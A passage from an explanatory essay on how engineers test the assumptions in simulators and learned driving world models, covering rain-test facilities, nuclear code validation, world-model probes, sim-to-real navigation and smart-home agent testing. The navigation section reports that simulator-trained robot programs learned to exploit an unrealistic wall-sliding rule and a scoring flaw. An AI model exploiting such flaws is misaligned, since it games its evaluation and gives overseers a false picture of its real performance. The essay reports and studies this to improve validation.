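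To summarise the comparison, they gave each point a realism score, which would be 1 if its drops matched the average of natural samples of similar intensity. The score falls as the overall pattern departs from natural rain, with extra penalties for kinds of drop that the natural samples lack. A car drives through many points, so the team then calculated an equivalent intensity for each straight path along the lane:

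R = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where Rᵢ is the intensity at point i and wᵢ is its realism score. Points with realistic drops count for more. On path I, for example, the plain average was about 11.0 mm/h but the equivalent intensity was only 8.4, because the more realistic points on that path were the drier ones.

Last, the team measured the sensor itself. They placed a dummy 20 metres from a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and recorded how many points it detected on the dummy and how strongly they reflected. For comparison, they had 728 sets of measurements taken in natural rain with the same type of lidar and dummy.

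| Path | Average intensity (mm/h) | Equivalent intensity (mm/h) | Realism score | Lidar response compared with natural rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.4 ± 0.95 | 0.49 | too many points |
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.75 | 0.23 | at or below the low end |
| III | 15.2 | 13.0 ± 1.55 | 0.25 | at or below the low end |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.31 | 0.43 | close |
| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.87 | 0.69 | too many points |
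| VI | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.34 | 0.46 | close |

The same setting produced about two and a half times as much rain on path II as on path V, although the two paths are less than 2.4 metres apart. The drops were least realistic on the wettest paths and most realistic on path V, but the lidar picked out the dummy more easily on path V than it does in natural rain of that intensity. A team that had checked only the drops would have chosen path V and might have overestimated how well the sensor works in rain.

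Xia and colleagues recommend paths IV and VI. Ordinary measures of how evenly the rain falls would have led to the same choice, so here the extra measurements mainly showed what was wrong with the other paths. The ± ranges start from the scatter of intensity along each path, and the team widen them if the drops are unrealistic or the lidar responds abnormally. Because the team choose how much to widen them, the ranges are more like a warning score than a measured error. The team do not present the lidar results as further proof that their method works, because they had already used those results to calculate the ranges and using them again would be circular.

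Some assumptions remain in the method. The team estimated the rain on path VI from its neighbours instead of measuring it, so its average is exactly halfway between those for paths IV and V. This assumes that the rain changes smoothly from one path to the next, but the team had just found that the spray was patchy. The lidar beam also passed through 20 metres of air, while the detailed map covers 7.2 metres. The study covers one setting at one facility.

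Still, the disdrometer readings are an independent test, because they don't depend on a driving simulator's predictions. Without such readings, a team can draw the wrong conclusions from sensor data. In another experiment that Xia and colleagues cite, a lidar detected fewer points on a target as the nominal rain grew heavier, but the number partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed this to a different arrangement of nozzles, which changed the drops and where they fell. A simulator fitted to the nominal figures would predict that the lidar detects more points at 120 mm/h than in somewhat lighter rain.

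### Range, size and averaging

A measurement supports an assumption only under conditions similar to those of the measurement. The natural rain samples from Zhengzhou stop at 20 mm/h, so they can't show whether the drops are realistic in the test facilities that spray more than 100 mm/h. The NRC asks developers to test every closure relationship over the full range of conditions in the accident they are modelling, and it is particularly concerned about formulas fitted to data without any physical theory. Such a formula may be badly wrong just outside the range of the data, even if it is accurate within that range.

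Size causes similar problems. A model water tank built at one tenth of the real tank's length, width and height has a hundredth of the wall area but holds only a thousandth of the water. Each litre therefore has ten times as much wall around it, and the water loses heat too quickly. Nuclear engineers call such effects scaling distortions. They can correct some of them, for example by changing the heating or the flow, but the NRC considers it difficult or impossible to build a test facility that matches a power plant in every respect. Engineers therefore have to choose which ratios to preserve and estimate how much the others matter. *A state-of-the-art report on scaling in system thermal-hydraulics applications* (Nuclear Energy Agency, 2017) reviews the subject.

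Component tests have an advantage over tests of a whole plant because engineers can often build a single part at full size. Records from real plants avoid the problem of scale altogether, and they may be enough for a simple event, such as a pump stopping. For a complicated accident, the NRC accepts them only as supporting evidence, since the instruments in a working plant usually don't record enough detail to test a particular formula.

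Averaging can mislead people even if every measurement is accurate. Suppose a road alternates between 100-metre stretches with a grip of 0.8 and 0.4, and a survey reports the average, 0.6. A simulator that uses this value predicts that a car travelling at 20 m/s will need 34 metres to stop once its brakes take hold. But the car needs 25.5 metres if it brakes on a good stretch and 51 metres on a bad one. The average is correct for the road as a whole, but predicting a particular stop requires the grip where the car brakes.

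The rain study has a version of this problem. Each natural sample describes one place for one minute, while a car at 10 m/s would cross the measured area in about 0.7 seconds. The car would meet several kinds of rain in that time, and a one-minute sample from a fixed instrument cannot capture changes that fast. This is partly why Xia and colleagues report how much the intensity varies along a path as well as its average.

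### Lenhard's objection

All these methods assume that a simulator's parts have their own meaning. In *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2016), the philosopher Johannes Lenhard argues that builders of large simulators tend to destroy this property as they work.

Lenhard starts from Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who each make watches of 1,000 pieces. Whenever the telephone rings, whatever they are assembling falls apart. Tempus adds one piece at a time and has to start again from nothing. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces and joins those into larger units, so each interruption undoes very little work. Engineers value this modular design because they can understand, test and replace each unit separately. Lenhard thinks the many people who imagine a simulator as a gigantic watch of this sort are mistaken.

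One reason is tuning. Climate modellers have well-established equations for large-scale air movements, but a set of their simplified cloud formulas typically has more than two dozen adjustable parameters, most of which don't correspond clearly to anything physical. Modellers adjust one parameter to improve the whole model's results, such as average cloud cover over the tropics, while keeping the others at their current values, so each adjustment also compensates for some of the errors elsewhere in the model. After years of tuning, a parameter's value makes sense only inside that model.

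His other reason is that simulators can contain kludges, which are clumsy repairs that work. Lenhard visited a laboratory where chemical engineers were simulating an absorption column, a large steel vessel in which chemical reactions take place. They had built their simulator partly from commercial software whose code they could not see and which people in their field knew to be poor. To get sensible results, they altered their own code to work around the commercial software's faults. These alterations had no basis in chemistry and would look like mistakes to anyone who examined them separately.

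Lenhard worries that after enough tuning and repair, a simulator may have no separate parts left to test. This differs from the more familiar problem that well-tested parts can interact unexpectedly once engineers join them, which integral-effects tests exist to deal with. In the draft of *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, he wrote that modularity "degenerates", which he softened to "tends to degenerate" in the journal version. In both, he regards tuning and kludges as unavoidable to some extent. He concludes in the draft that testing the behaviour of the whole simulator becomes even more important.

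The objection is strongest for parameters that exist only inside a model. It is weaker for quantities such as a driver's reaction time, which is about one second whatever the simulator contains. But tuning causes a practical problem here too. If the team corrects only the delay in the faulty braking simulator, its prediction at 20 m/s, which had been right, becomes 10 metres too long, even though the simulator now has one error instead of two. A team that judges every change by its effect on predictions would put the false delay back. Lenhard describes the same obstacle in climate science, where modellers judge a new cloud formula with a better theoretical basis against an old one they have spent years tuning.

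In Randall and Wielicki's procedure, described earlier, modellers settle each formula before they test the whole model. Similarly, the NRC says developers must run all their tests on one frozen version of the model, because even small changes can affect results that seemed unrelated, and must use the same options in the tests as in the calculations for the real plant. This stops them from adjusting a formula to suit one experiment and readjusting it for the next.

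Teams can also test a part whose parameters mean nothing on their own, if they can measure its inputs and outputs. For example, they could feed observed temperatures and humidities into a set of cloud formulas and compare the predicted clouds with the real ones. If modellers have tuned the formulas to hide an error elsewhere in the model, the formulas may fail this test even though the whole model predicts well. The team would then know that the model's success may depend on errors cancelling out.

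*Verification and Validation of Simulations Against Holism* (Jebeile and Ardourel, 2019) discusses the argument that computer models raise the Duhem problem again, because nobody can test their assumptions about the world separately from the approximations that let a computer solve the equations. The NRC partly addresses this by having developers run the program on problems with known exact solutions, and having reviewers check that the program doesn't create or lose mass or energy as it calculates. These checks catch some computational errors before anyone compares the model with an experiment, but exact solutions exist mostly for simple problems.

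Separate and integral tests together rule out many more errors than either would alone. If every important part has passed its own test and the frozen model then predicts a varied set of integral experiments, including the intermediate measurements, any compensating errors would have to be small or well hidden. But both kinds of test can miss an effect that nobody thought to include. Nuclear engineers decide what to test by ranking the phenomena in an accident by importance, and the NRC acknowledges that the early stages of this ranking rely heavily on expert opinion and can be subjective. Engineers also use runs of the model to produce the ranking. If the model leaves out an important phenomenon, those runs will not reveal it, and the engineers may never build the experiment that would. The NRC therefore expects them to revise the ranking as experimental results come in, and its reviewers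 may analyse for themselves which phenomena matter.

Lenhard's problem is most extreme in learned world models, because training adjusts all of a network's parameters together and no single parameter represents the road's grip. In a system like NVIDIA's, engineers can still test the separate program that moves the car against real braking. They can't test the video network this way, so they have to infer its assumptions by changing its inputs and observing how the output changes.

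## Probing learned world models by changing their inputs

A learned world model has no labelled parts to measure, so engineers change one input, such as how hard the car brakes, keep the rest of the scene the same and see how the output changes. From this they infer what the model assumes, but they need evidence from outside the model, such as measurements of a real stop, to judge whether that assumption is true.

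This probe is less independent than timing drivers, because the engineers infer the assumption from the model's output, where one error can still hide another. Its advantage is that the engineers choose the inputs, so they can try actions that are rare in the training data and that a test on more recordings of the same kind would rarely include.

### The action-coverage gap

Developers usually train driving world models on recordings of people driving. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, describe what a network learns from such recordings as a conditional probability,

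p(o′ | o, a)

where o is the current observation, such as a camera image, a is the action, and o′ is the next observation. The recordings provide evidence about this probability only for combinations of o and a that actually occurred. People brake hard when something is in the way and almost never on an empty road. Driving software might brake hard on an empty road because it has mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian. The world model will still generate a video of what follows, but its training data contained almost nothing to base that video on. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. The video may give no sign of the problem, since predictions for unfamiliar actions can stay coherent while getting the causes wrong, as the survey *World Models* (2026) points out.

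Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, give a formula for how many clips of an action are missing. For an action b in a scene x, the shortfall is

d(x, b) = n × (1 / (k × M) − π(b | x)), or zero if this is negative

where n is the number of training clips, k is the number of possible actions, and π(b | x) is how often the people in the recordings chose b in such a scene. M is a limit that the user sets on how far below an equal share an action may fall. Suppose there are 10,000 clips and ten actions, and M is 20 (invented figures). Each action should then make up at least 0.5% of the clips, which is 50. An action that people chose 0.1% of the time is 40 clips short, and one they never chose is 50 short. If an action is merely rare, developers can give its few clips extra weight in training. If nobody ever took it, there is nothing to weight,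 and someone has to perform the action and record the result. Doubling the number of ordinary recordings would not help.

People also choose actions for reasons that the camera may not record. Suppose drivers brake gently whenever they feel ice under the wheels. The recordings would contain hard braking only on good surfaces, and a network could learn that hard braking always gives a short stop. Software that brakes hard on invisible ice would then look safe in the model. Statisticians therefore distinguish p(o′ | o, a), which describes what followed an action when people chose it, from p(o′ | o, do(a)), which describes what follows if someone imposes it. Kim and colleagues assume that the two are equal in their data. A team that trains on road recordings would have to justify that assumption separately.

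### The admissibility ladder

Teams test driving software inside a world model to get a verdict, such as whether the software avoided a pedestrian. Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels, L0 to L4, that a world model should progress through before anyone accepts its verdicts as safety evidence. They adapted the levels from older standards for simulators and road vehicles.

| Level | What developers must show | What this tests |
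|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The video looks realistic and holds together over time | Appearance |
| L1, action-robust | Different commands produce correspondingly different videos | The assumption that the model responds to actions |
| L2, envelope-declared | Within stated conditions and a stated length of time, the responses match reality; the system detects and refuses inputs outside them | Assumptions about how the world responds, and where they stop holding |
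| L3, failure-attributable | Engineers can tell whether a failure at or beyond the boundary came from the simulator or the software | The source of a failure |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Software that does well in simulation also does well in reality | Verdicts |

Only L1 and L2 test assumptions. L1 is easy to pass, because a model only needs to show its car turning left on command, even if no real car could turn so sharply. L2 uses physical measurements. It resembles the NRC's demand that developers test each formula over the full range of conditions in an accident, but the range is harder to state for a world model. The designers of an ordinary simulator specify the conditions it should cover, whereas a world model's limits depend on its training data.

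L4 compares verdicts with physical outcomes, so a model whose errors cancel out could still do well there. The ladder partly guards against this by requiring a model to pass L1 and L2 before it reaches L4. Oefinger and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the levels are in the right order and whether they are sufficient together.

### A trial on two driving models

The same team tried the lower levels on two publicly available driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They used 400 clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres. For each clip, the model received a path to follow and generated a video. A separate network, the ACT-Estimator, estimated from the video which manoeuvre the car had made and where it had gone.

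The researchers checked this measuring tool before scoring either model. On real clips with known paths, its estimates were off by 0.77 metres on average. A rule-based method of naming manoeuvres agreed with it on 93.4% of the clips. The researchers also scored Vista videos that the tool's makers had released, and reproduced the published result that Vista followed 30.7% of its commands. Without such checks, a fault in the tool could be mistaken for a fault in the world model. But the first two checks used real driving, and generated video contains distortions that might cause errors in the tool's estimates. The third check shows only that the researchers applied the tool as its makers had.

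| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Video Distance (lower is more realistic) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Share of commanded manoeuvres followed (chance is 0.125) | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Share of videos ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Time for which the average error stayed within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

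Fréchet Video Distance compares statistical features of generated and real video. Vista scores slightly better than Epona on this measure, and more clearly better on a variant that gives more weight to motion, but Epona does better on every measure of how well a model follows commands. A team that chose by realism would therefore pick the model that is worse at following the software's commands, though a comparison of two models can't show how often the two qualities conflict. The comparison was also a little uneven, because the researchers used the released Vista videos but generated Epona's themselves, with an adapter that converted the commands into Epona's format.

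The 1.8-metre limit is half the width of an American traffic lane. It applies to the average error over the whole period, and because that average grew roughly in proportion to time, the error at the end of the period must have been about twice as large, or around 3.4 metres. Vista stayed within the limit for less time than an emergency stop from 72 km/h on dry asphalt, which takes about 2.5 seconds once the brakes take hold. Both models were also poor at starting and stopping, perhaps partly because the categories for those manoeuvres have blurred boundaries. This weakness is a concern for anyone who wants to test emergency braking.

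The trial reached only part of L2. The researchers checked whether each generated path matched the command, but not whether a real car would have moved that way. They did not test whether either model could detect and reject unfamiliar inputs, and they had no evidence for L3 or L4, which require records of real failures and real outcomes. The earlier comparison of 12 video models with CarSim came closer to testing the physical part of L2, but it used another simulator as its reference.

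### Deciding when to distrust a model

Kim and colleagues have a partial answer to the problem of refusal. They study planners, which are programs that use a world model to imagine the result of each possible action and then pick one. They measure a planner's regret, which is how much worse its choice turns out than the best available action. For each fixed action b, they calculate a certificate that has this form:

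C(b) = G(b) − ε × W(b)

G(b) is how much better the world model predicts the planner will do than someone who always takes b. ε is the model's typical error on clips held back from training. W(b) measures how differently the planner and b behave, and becomes large if either relies on actions that are rare in the training data. The team trusts the model if the certificate, C(b), stays above a small negative tolerance for every b. Suppose G(b) is 0.2 and ε is 0.1 (invented figures). If W(b) is 1, C(b) is 0.1 and the model passes for that b. If W(b) is 5, C(b) is −0.3 and the model fails, although it predicts the same gain.

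In a simulated task where a robot pushes objects across a table, decisions that passed a single-scene version of this test had an average regret of 0.06, against 0.38 for those that failed. In a task with a simulated robot arm, the figures were 0.07 and 0.38. Video quality did not indicate which decisions were good. In one example, a sharp video showed the arm reaching its target, but the action failed when the arm carried it out. A blurred and ghosted video from a corrected model led to the best available action.

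The certificate addresses coverage better than accuracy. Its error term comes from clips with the same origin as the training data, so it would not reflect a fault shared by all the recordings, such as a camera that makes every distance look too short.

### Comparing two futures from the same moment

Some recent work tests a model's response to actions more directly, by starting from one moment, applying two different actions and comparing the results. According to *Twin Rollouts* (2026), nearly all evaluations of interactive video models instead look at how well the model continues a single sequence. One way to get the correct outcome for each action is to save the state of an ordinary simulator and run it from there once with each action. Each run is then compared with the world model's video. Nobody can rerun a real street this way, so the reference is again a simulator.

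Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, describe a failure they call counterfactual collapse, in which a model predicts futures that look plausible but barely differ when the actions should have different consequences. They developed a score for how well a model separates such futures, and it correlated with planning success at 0.94 or higher across five types of model. They tested only those five types, all trained from scratch, so the score may work less well for systems built on large pretrained networks.

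A model's predictions for different actions can also contradict each other. If its video of hard braking implies a grip of 0.8 and its video of a sharp swerve on the same road implies 0.3, at least one must be wrong. *OneWorld* (2026) presents a training method that encourages a model's predictions for different actions to imply compatible physics. Engineers could look for such contradictions without real measurements, although two consistent videos may both imply the wrong grip.

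Accident investigators often want to know whether a different action would have prevented a crash in the same circumstances, including any that nobody recorded. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) offers a proof that a model trained only on what happened can't answer this by itself, however much data it has. If a hidden current pushes a boat off course, the model can predict what usually follows from turning left, but not what would have followed in that current. The paper proposes adding the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions to the observed outcome. On four simulators, this raised the share of variation in outcomes that the predictions explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. The method assumes that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, as an engine and a current do. That assumption fails on ice, which limits the force that the brakes can produce.

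*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) makes a more optimistic claim. It describes a model of a robot arm that followed entirely new sequences of actions, and concludes that the model had learned how commands relate to movement instead of memorising its training sequences. It supports this with pictured examples, which show that the model sometimes follows new sequences, but not how often it fails or how much the new sequences differed from the training sequences.

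### Whether a perception system uses the same evidence

A steering system under test can choose the same angle for a real photograph and its simulated version for different reasons. For example, it could be following the lane markings in the photograph and an odd patch of sky in the simulated image. If a team decides that the simulated image is good enough for testing because the angles match, its next simulated test might miss a failure that would occur on a real road.

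In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) directly compare the evidence a system uses in real and simulated images, with a measure they call decisive-feature fidelity. They start with a real image and summarise the system's output as one number, such as the steering angle. A search program then changes the image as little as possible to move that number by about 0.1. The places where the pixels changed most form a map of the evidence that matters to the output. The researchers repeat the search for the simulated version of the image, average both maps over a 16 by 16 grid and calculate the mean squared difference between them. A low value means similar parts of the two images were decisive. A second version of the measure sorts the evidence by type of object, such as road, pole or sky, to show where any difference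 comes from.

The researchers applied the method to 96 pairs of images from three driving scenes. Each pair consisted of a real photograph from KITTI, a collection of driving recordings, and a generated twin with the same camera position. Three perception systems, which the researchers left unchanged, predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. Of the ten image generators that produced the twins, one had ordinary training, three had extra training to preserve the perception systems' outputs, and six had extra training to preserve the decisive evidence.

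Matching outputs were not a reliable sign of matching evidence. If they had been, the rank correlation between output agreement and map difference would have been strongly negative, but it was +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. Of the 2,880 combinations of image pair, generator and system, 426 (14.8%) looked good by the usual measures but had a large difference in decisive evidence. That is only slightly more than the 13.5% the researchers would expect if looking good were unrelated to the difference in evidence. These combinations looked good only relative to the others, because many of the twins were poor. For lane lines, the average agreement between outputs was just 0.12, where 1 is perfect.

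A weak correlation could also mean that the new measure picks up only noise, so Safaei and colleagues built a test with a known answer. They trained one copy of the steering system to read the steering angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image. They trained another copy on similar images in which the patch was useless, so it had to keep using the road. On 60 new images, they set the patch to match the original system's own prediction. Both copies agreed with the original equally well, so comparing outputs could not distinguish them. The first copy's evidence map was concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, compared with 0.7 times for the second copy's. The first copy's maps also differed from the original's about twice as much as the second copy's did.

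This control worked only for steering, and a similar construction failed for the other two systems. When the researchers produced the maps by another standard method, agreement between outputs still did not reliably indicate matching evidence. The two methods agreed closely on the size of the differences for drivable area (a rank correlation of 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11), so the measure is too unreliable to rank generators. Training the generators to preserve decisive evidence brought no significant improvement, contrary to an earlier result from some of the same researchers.

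Safaei and colleagues recommend using the measure to screen simulated scenes, treating a large difference as a reason to inspect a scene more closely. A small difference rules out only one of several possible concerns and does not show that a system is safe. The whole comparison took about 50 minutes on one graphics processor, so it is a quick way to choose which scenes to check against real driving first. Their evidence covers single images from one family of datasets, and they make no claim about video or how a car would behave.

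### The inductive-bias probe

The ice example showed how a network could predict well from a false rule. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in a setting where the true rule is known. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. The transformer predicted the orbits of unfamiliar planets with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

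Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law applies to many problems besides orbits, such as the path of a cannonball. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network's knowledge was like Kepler's or like Newton's.

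Their method, the inductive-bias probe, examines how a network generalises from very little data. They made 100 small datasets in which the answer depended only on the planets' true state (their masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They gave a separate copy of the network a little extra training on each dataset, then looked at its answers for new cases. A network that had organised its knowledge around the true state should give similar answers for planets in similar states and different answers otherwise, but the transformer often did the opposite.

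In another test, they trained the network further to predict the force on a planet, then used a search program to find a formula that matched its predictions. For five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When they applied the same procedure to a simple model with access to the true state, it recovered Newton's law every time, so the search was not at fault.

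Experiments with the board game Othello show that a network can make correct predictions without representing the state correctly. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move. When researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, they often produced one that contained errors but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board, so they had retained enough information for their original task.

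A low score on the probe shows that a network does not organise its answers around the true state, but the network can still have learned something useful. A transformer with no training on games scored better on the probe than one trained on millions of them, yet the trained one was far better at judging which player had more pieces (96% accuracy against 75%). Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores also did better at new tasks about the board, but they omit the plus or minus signs from the correlations, so readers cannot tell from the figures alone whether the relationship is positive or negative.

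### A reply from Stanford

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were neighbours. Its internal map of space was still distorted after training, and a network can't learn a force that depends on distance without a good map.

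Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise in training to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100, the features of the ellipse could be read almost perfectly from the network's internal activity (an R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9), which resembled Kepler's account of orbits. With only two, the force could be read better (about 0.999) than the features of the ellipse, which resembled Newton's account.

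The network that resembled Kepler's approach predicted the orbits more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise. A team that followed Friedman's advice and judged the two networks by their predictions would choose it, correctly for undisturbed orbits. But if a rocket pushed the planet off course, most of the 100 positions would belong to the old orbit, and the fitted ellipse would presumably be wrong for some time afterwards. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would work better in unfamiliar situations.

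Liu and colleagues' result answers only part of the original criticism. All their planets orbit a star of the same mass, whereas Vafa and colleagues used stars of many masses. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's velocity but not the mass of its star, so the two-position network would not work on the original data without further changes. The two groups also measured different things. Liu and colleagues showed that the force could be read from inside the network, but Vafa and colleagues had already argued that a network may contain such information without using it.

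Both methods require researchers to say in advance what they are looking for. They can do this for gravity, and for tyre grip, where engineers know roughly how stopping distance should change with speed. It is much harder for the behaviour of other drivers, because nobody has a law like Newton's to check what the network has learned about them.

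## Comparing simulated verdicts with physical outcomes and with other simulators

A team can run the same scenario in the simulator and in reality and compare the outcomes, even if it can't say in advance what the simulator should get right. This matched comparison can expose a false assumption that nobody had thought to question. But it tests the simulator's output rather than testing each assumption independently, so a mismatch doesn't identify the faulty assumption, and a match may come from errors that cancel out.

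Teams that can't try a scenario in reality sometimes run it in a second simulator instead. Researchers in climate science have debated whether agreement between two models is evidence that they are accurate, and recent work on smart homes tests this in practice.

### Robots that slid along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) examines whether navigation programs that do well in Habitat, the simulator behind a 2019 competition, also do well on a real robot. The task was PointGoal navigation, in which a robot starts in an unfamiliar space and has to reach a point knowing only its distance and direction. The researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in a laboratory in three layouts, scanned each with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat. They then tested nine programs, all trained in simulation, on identical routes in both places. The 405 real runs took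 about 40 hours, and the 405 simulated runs took less than a minute.

A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal. With settings close to the competition's, nearly all the programs succeeded on almost every simulated run, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. For a second score, which also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.60. On that score, nine of the 36 pairs of programs ranked in the opposite order in reality.

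When the researchers looked for the cause, they found that a simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping. Many simulators and video games allow sliding because it makes a character easier for people to steer. The real robot has bump sensors that stop it on contact. Some programs had learned to exploit the sliding, and the scoring made this worse by measuring each move as a straight line from start to finish. A robot that slid round a corner was therefore scored as if it had taken a short cut through the wall.

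This kind of error is more dangerous when people use a simulator to train a program than when they use it only for prediction. The program tries millions of actions and keeps those that score well, including ones that score well only because an assumption is false.

When the researchers turned sliding off, the correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the second score, and the number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five. A later navigation study, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), also turned sliding off to prevent its programs from exploiting it.

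### Tuning a simulator to match the real runs

Driving a robot into a wall is an independent test that anyone can use to confirm that the sliding rule is false. The matched comparison was useful because it gave the researchers a reason to check the rule.

The researchers also used the real runs to calibrate how much random error the simulated robot's movements should have. The competition's simulator had none, but a real robot commanded to turn 30 degrees never turns exactly 30 degrees. The team used a model of these errors that other researchers had built from motion-capture measurements. They tried 11 levels of error, from none to the full measured amount, with sliding on and off, and compared each combination with the same real runs. The best match had no movement errors at all, so calibration favoured an assumption known to be false of real robots. Kadian and colleagues suspect that the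 error model did not suit their conditions. Leaving the errors out may also have compensated for a fault elsewhere in the simulator.

The improved correlations are also probably somewhat inflated, because they are the best results from 22 combinations of settings and the team calculated them from the same runs it had used to choose the settings. The team did not repeat the real trials in another building.

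Kadian and colleagues argue, much as Friedman did, that people should judge a simulator mainly by how well it predicts and not by its realism. They wanted to find out which of two programs is better, and a correlation suits that purpose. A safety team usually needs to know how often one particular program will fail, which a correlation doesn't show. If three programs succeed in 99%, 95% and 90% of simulated runs but only 59%, 55% and 50% of real ones, the correlation is still a perfect 1. Even with the improved settings, one program got 0.44 on the second score in Habitat but 0.58 in reality.

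A good match can also depend on how forgiving the task is. *X2Real* (2026) trained a robot arm's controller only on real demonstrations, then compared its simulated and real results on eight tasks. The correlation between success rates was 0.96 for general handling tasks, but fell to 0.74 when tasks that need precision were included. The paper found that in the general tasks the controller could often overcome the simulator's errors by trying again, whereas a failed attempt at a precision task hurt its chances of success more. The high correlation therefore partly reflects the controller's ability to recover from mistakes, and is weaker evidence that the simulator's physics is accurate than it might seem.

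Comparing individual scenarios avoids some of these problems. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a simulator to find useful test cases for an automated car, then ran selected cases with the real car on a track. This approach can show which cases pass in simulation but fail in reality, as well as whether the averages are similar.

### False clearance in a smart home

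A case that passes in simulation and fails in reality is a false clearance. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, define the risk of one as

FCR = Pr(failure in reality | pass in simulation)

which is the share of simulated passes that fail when someone tries them. They report this separately from the overall rate of agreement, which can be misleading. If a system fails in 2% of real cases, a simulator that passes everything will agree with reality 98% of the time without ever detecting a failure.

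The study concerns AI agents that control smart homes, which developers often test in simulated homes before anyone uses them in real ones. An agent might see on camera that the family car has left, then turn off the lights and the plug that powers a heater. The researchers used lights because they could not safely rehearse failures with a heater. They ran the same commands in a simulator called SimuHome and in an occupied home, where they monitored the lamps with a camera.

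In each session, the researchers checked the camera before counting its readings. They measured brightness in five frames with the light on and five with it off. The two medians had to differ by at least 10 units and at least 20 times the typical scatter between frames. The researchers then fixed the threshold between on and off halfway between the medians, so that nobody could move it after seeing the results. If the camera failed the check, they recorded no verdict instead of assuming a pass. They discarded one early session because midday light had washed out the contrast, and another because the camera could not distinguish two lamps at dusk.

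SimuHome passed all 240 trials in the main set of light tests. The number of false clearances among them depends on what counts as success and when it is checked.

| What the team checked | False clearances among 240 simulated passes |
|---|---|
| The command's completion, at the moment set for checking it | 240 |
| The state reported by the home's software, after a short delay | 20 |
| The light itself, seen by the camera after a short delay | 42 |
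| The final state, once everything had settled | 0 |

The delays were fractions of a second, and at delays of up to a quarter of a second, every failure the camera detected happened when the agent was turning a light off. In an earlier pilot, the agent turned a light off five times and checked it after a tenth of a second. The simulator passed all five trials and the home's software usually reported that the light was off, but the camera showed it still shining every time.

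SimuHome's verdicts rest on the assumption that success is a settled state. A real light stays on for a time after the agent issues the command to turn it off, and the software may report the change before the light goes out. The assumption is accurate once enough time has passed, as the last row of the table shows. A matched comparison of final states alone would have found 240 matches in 240 trials and missed the false assumption about timing.

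The researchers found it because they checked each run at several points. The NRC asks nuclear engineers to compare intermediate measurements for the same reason. The researchers' result is easier to interpret than the robot success rates because little happens between the command and the lamp's response. Filming a lamp to see when it goes dark is close to a component test of the delay.

A quarter-second delay rarely matters for a lamp, but it matters more if an agent checks a device immediately and bases its next action on what it finds. Zhan and colleagues cite a result from SimuHome's developers, who raised one agent's success rate at changing lights from 44% to 62% by waiting three seconds before evaluating it. Some delays are much longer. When someone switched on a television without using the agent, the home's software kept reporting the old state for more than two and a half minutes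 in the two cases the team could time properly.

The 42 failures give a false clearance risk of 17.5%. Because the simulator passed every trial, this figure is the share of trials that failed in reality. More trials with short delays would have raised it, so it is not a fixed property of SimuHome. Zhan and colleagues accept this and say that researchers must measure the risk again if they change the scenarios, delay, equipment or instrument.

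The true failure rate could be above zero even in the row with no failures. By a common rule of thumb, zero failures in n independent trials rules out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 3/n, or 1.25% for 240 trials. Repeated trials with the same lamps in the same home are not fully independent, so the true limit is higher. Matched comparisons of this size can find common errors, but they can't show that a simulated pass is reliable enough when the possible harm is rare and serious.

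### Predicting which passes will fail

If false clearances follow a pattern, a team may be able to predict them in cases it has not measured. To look for one, Zhan and colleagues ran 586 calibration trials in nine sessions. Some used real devices and others used the home's real software with virtual devices. A single trial could test several definitions of success, so they obtained 1,070 simulated passes to compare with outcomes. They sorted these into groups of similar cases and estimated the risk for each group as

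r = (k + ½) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of simulated passes in the group and k is how many of them failed. If none of nine passes failed, the estimate is 0.05. The added half stops a small group without failures from producing an estimate of zero.

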